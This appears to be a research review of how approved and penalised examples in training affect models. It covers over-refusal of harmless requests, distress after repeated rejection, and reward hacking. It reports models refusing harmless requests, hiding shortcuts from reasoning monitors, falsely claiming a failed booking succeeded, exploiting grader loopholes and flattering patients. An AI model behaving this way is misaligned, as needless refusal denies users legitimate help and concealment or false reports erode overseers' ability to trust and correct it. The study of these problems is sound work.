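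Recent experiments mostly point to approved refusals as the reason models refuse harmless requests. In one test in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests purely by imitation refused nearly all of them, but also became much more likely to refuse harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that this happens because harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to associate refusal with all of it. For example, a model that learns to refuse a request for a step-by-step guide to stealing a car may also refuse a request for a step-by-step guide to washing one. In the tested models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this harmless wording than the ones they answered.

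The form of the approved refusals may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a safety dataset and found that most refusals opened with a standard phrase before giving a reason. Training on such examples reinforces the same opening words whatever the request.

Strengthening refusal in general also seems to make models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers amplified the internal signals that accompany refusal, and both refusal rates rose. The gap between the two rates was widest at moderate strengths and closed as the signals grew stronger.

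Some studies vary the share of "negative" examples, but the term doesn't always mean criticism. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a question-answering model for banks. Its negative examples are questions that the supplied documents can't answer, and the approved response is to say so. The developers tried shares from 10 to 30 percent and got the best results at 22 percent. The model made up answers when it was trained on too few of these examples, and it declined too many answerable questions when the share was above 26 percent. In *MOSAIC* (2026), negative examples are requests that the model should keep answering, so adding them reduces over-refusal. The benefit nearly stopped growing once there were as many negative examples as positive ones. Both models learned from approved responses, so neither result shows what a larger share of penalised answers would do.

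*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) comes closer to comparing praise with criticism. It trained vision-language models to decline questions whose answers weren't in the image. Supervised finetuning and ORPO, which adds a penalty for rejected answers, raised refusal rates to between 84 and 95 percent. With DPO, the rates were 31 and 40 percent for two models and 89 percent for another. Adding criticism didn't consistently produce more refusals. Declining was the right response to these questions, so the rates measure how readily models learn to decline, not how often they decline wrongly. The researchers detected no needless refusals on a harmless control set.

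In Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment, models refused less after training meant to make them refuse more. The best evidence that criticism reduces helpfulness comes from Duan and colleagues, whose model scored lower for helpfulness after training that only penalised harmful answers. But the lower score could reflect needless refusals or other kinds of damage. A proper test would keep the prompts and the approved answers fixed, vary only the weight on the rejected answers, and count refusals and hedged answers to harmless requests.

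### Distress after repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected their answers several times. The tasks were number puzzles with no solution, simple questions such as the capital of France, and tasks from real users' conversations. The researchers collected 4,000 responses per model, and an AI judge scored each for negative emotion from 0 to 10. A second judge scored within one point of the first on 78 percent of the responses checked.

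Over 70 percent of eight-turn conversations with Gemma-3-27B, Google's open-weight model, reached a score of 5 or more, which the researchers count as strong negative emotion. The figure was below 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth, and its worst responses broke down into capital letters, crying emojis and pleas to stop. The Gemini models stayed coherent but criticized themselves harshly. Gemini 2.5 Flash once said it would no longer respond to messages containing only "Wrong" or "Incorrect".

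"Distress" here describes the text the model produces. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether that text reflects an internal state, a role the model is playing, or patterns learned from how people write about frustration.

The rejections contributed to Gemma's negative emotion beyond the effect of being stuck on a puzzle. When the researchers replaced them with neutral messages such as "Continue", the model's average negative-emotion score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7. Seeing its own earlier replies also contributed. With the rejections kept, about 80 percent of responses to the puzzles showed strong negative emotion by the fifth turn when the model could see those replies, compared with about 14 percent when they were hidden.

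These controls show that criticism *within a conversation* triggers the distress. They provide no evidence about the effects of criticism during training, which changes the model's parameters, whereas a user's complaint only changes the text the model is responding to.

### Where the distress comes from

To find out when the tendency arises, Soligo and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. Pretrained models only continue text, so the researchers gave each model the beginning of a reply to complete. They took these beginnings from 20 of Gemma's distressed responses, cut off early or just before the first emotional words, and reworded them so that Gemma's style wouldn't favour one model.

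The pretrained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly. Post-training raised negative emotion scores for Gemma and lowered them for the other two. After neutral openings, 6 percent of post-trained Gemma's continuations showed strong negative emotion, compared with 2 percent for pretrained Gemma and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

The study doesn't show that negative feedback caused the distress. The researchers had no access to Gemma's post-training data or to versions saved during training, so they couldn't isolate the cause. Qwen and OLMo also went through preference training, which includes criticism, but were calmer. If criticism contributed to Gemma's distress, the effect must have depended on which answers were criticised, how heavily, or what else the model was learning.

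The distress could equally come from the approved examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports in an informal update that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised finetuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this claim to other models, and distress may not follow the same pattern. If it does, the source is more likely to be text Gemini learned to imitate than answers that training penalised.

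Developers may not recognise such text. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking finetuning data that would teach a model an unrelated trait, such as resisting shutdown. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight traits, all consisting of answers for the model to imitate. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the trait correctly in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

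A related conjecture is that a model trained on a lot of criticism comes to expect it, and so apologises or gives way before a user has objected. The rejection experiments offer little support for this. On prompts from real users, no model showed strong negative emotion before the third turn, by which time it had received two rejections. But milder signs, such as needless apologies, would have scored too low to count. Researchers could test the conjecture more directly by having versions of a model saved before and after preference training write the user's next message, then counting how often the imagined user complains.

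### Calm answers, with and without criticism

Soligo and colleagues also tried to train the distress away, using calm and frustrated answers that Gemma itself had written to impossible puzzles. To get the calm ones, they added reassuring messages to the prompts, kept only answers scoring 0 or 1, and removed the reassurance before training. They then compared two methods:

- **Supervised finetuning (praise only).** The model imitated 650 calm answers, mixed with 500 ordinary ones. This didn't reduce its distress, even on number puzzles. Another set of calm answers, in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it.
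- **DPO (praise and criticism).** The model trained once on 280 pairs, each with a calm answer preferred to a frustrated one. Across all the tests, responses with strong negative emotion fell from 35 to 0.3 percent.

Two thirds of the rejected answers scored only 3 for frustration, so criticizing fairly mild frustration was enough to produce the effect. The effect carried over from puzzles to ordinary questions and to conversations with ruder users, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding.

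The comparison between supervised training and DPO doesn't isolate the effect of criticism, because the supervised runs used twice the learning rate and went through the data twice. They also made the model wordier, which left more room for emotional remarks. On one group of puzzles, its average response grew from 447 words to 836, while DPO barely changed the length.

The answers chosen as calm examples were also not very calm. One that the judge scored 0 includes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." Supervised finetuning reinforces everything in an approved answer, including its apologies. In DPO, both answers in a pair often apologised, so the apologies largely cancelled out and the model mainly learned the difference between the calm answer and the frustrated one. This probably explains some of DPO's advantage, though nobody has tested it by training on calm answers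 without apologies.

A later study, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), suggests that praise alone can work with different examples. The researchers trained Gemma-3-27B to respond to a prompt containing a history of rejections as it would without them. The target answers came from the original model, with some edits to their tone, and the model learned them by ordinary imitation. On mathematical puzzles with up to 20 turns, its average frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54.

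The training that made the model calmer also made it far more likely to comply with harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

| Training | Average frustration score | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 49% |
| Imitating calm answers after rejections | 0.54 | 87% |
| Answering disguised harmful requests like plain ones | 0.81 | 51% |
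| Matching internal activity on prompts that invite flattery | 5.91 | 47% |

Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when it should refuse. The training in the third row lowered frustration almost as much and barely changed the success of jailbreaks, so reducing frustration doesn't have to make the model easier to jailbreak.

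The researchers also tried three alternatives to training on calm text, each of which made the model's internal activity the same with and without the rejections. All three increased the model's distress.

Evidence from Soligo and colleagues suggests that their DPO training changed the model's internal state as well as its words. Training six layers near the middle of the network worked almost as well as training all of them, whereas training only the later layers didn't work well. A measure of emotion inside the model also fell. However, the training didn't teach the model to recover from distress. When researchers gave it the beginning of an extremely distressed reply, 38 percent of its continuations still showed strong negative emotion, about as many as for the pretrained model.

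### Hiding a fault instead of avoiding it

A penalty can only act on the faults that a rater or program detects. If a model can commit the same fault openly or quietly, and the penalty usually falls on the open version, training shifts the model towards the quiet one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

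Praise can teach concealment too. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to claim success after a failed booking. Training keeps rewarding a fault as long as nobody notices it. Unreliable judgement therefore risks teaching concealment, whether it takes the form of praise or criticism. Criticism does so when it penalises the evidence of a fault instead of the fault itself.

### Penalising bad answers or leaving them out

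A developer who worries about these side effects could discard bad answers instead of penalising them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two approaches in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems with a loophole that let the model earn full marks without solving them. With no countermeasure, the model was exploiting the loophole by the end of all ten runs.

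The researchers tried two kinds of detector, one that reads the model's internal activity and one that uses an AI judge. Leaving out the answers that the activity detector flagged didn't stop the model from exploiting the loophole in ways that the detector missed, and leaving out those that the judge flagged brought no benefit. The softmax calculation suggests that leaving shortcuts out may fall short even when a detector catches all of them. Suppose a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, gives an ordinary wrong answer 70 percent of the time and takes the shortcut 10 percent of the time. Correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and the baseline is the average reward of the answers used. At a step size of 1, the average update has these effects:

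| Treatment of shortcuts | Correct | Wrong | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Left out | 25.0% | 64.2% | 10.7% |
| Reward of 0 | 24.9% | 64.7% | 10.4% |
| Reward of −1 | 24.4% | 66.5% | 9.1% |

Leaving shortcuts out of training makes them more likely, because training makes wrong answers less likely and some of the probability they lose goes to shortcuts. Even a reward of 0, which treats a shortcut like any other wrong answer, is too mild here, because shortcuts seldom come up and so receive few of the penalties. Only the reward of −1 makes shortcuts less likely, and it slightly slows progress on correct answers.

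In experiments by Wong and colleagues, penalties worth half as much as a correct solution failed to prevent the behaviour. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed it better, but strong penalties were also more likely to teach the model to escape detection. In the harshest version, 40 percent of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. In the runs with the activity detector, leaving out flagged answers kept the model from learning to disguise its internal activity.

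A detector's effectiveness depended most on whether its mistakes followed a pattern. The researchers simulated penalties that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time but wrong at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit. These penalties worked at least as well as realistic detectors of similar or higher accuracy. At 90 percent accuracy, the shortcut scored 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt at the problem.

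Giving the model more chances to earn praise for correct solutions also helped. On an easier set of problems, where the model initially solved 49 percent instead of 20 percent, only 60 percent of the runs without a countermeasure learned to exploit the loophole. In the worked example, if half the answers were correct and 40 percent were wrong, leaving shortcuts out would lower the share of shortcuts from 10 to 9.6 percent instead of raising it.

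Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to flattery. In a medical chat task, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion, and it learned to agree with patients too often. An improved set-up that left out flagged answers reduced this by 22 points but lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Another, which penalised flagged answers using a stronger AI judge, reduced it by 23 points with no loss of accuracy. Both reduced the problem to the level of a model trained without the half-point reward.

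The results were less even in a task that rewarded detailed biographies, where the model learned to invent facts. Penalties from the stronger judge stopped this almost completely, while leaving flagged answers out of training reduced it by only 9 points. However, the two methods used different detectors, and the one used for leaving answers out caught only about 30 percent of the invented material as the problem emerged. When the researchers switched that set-up back to penalties, it did slightly better.
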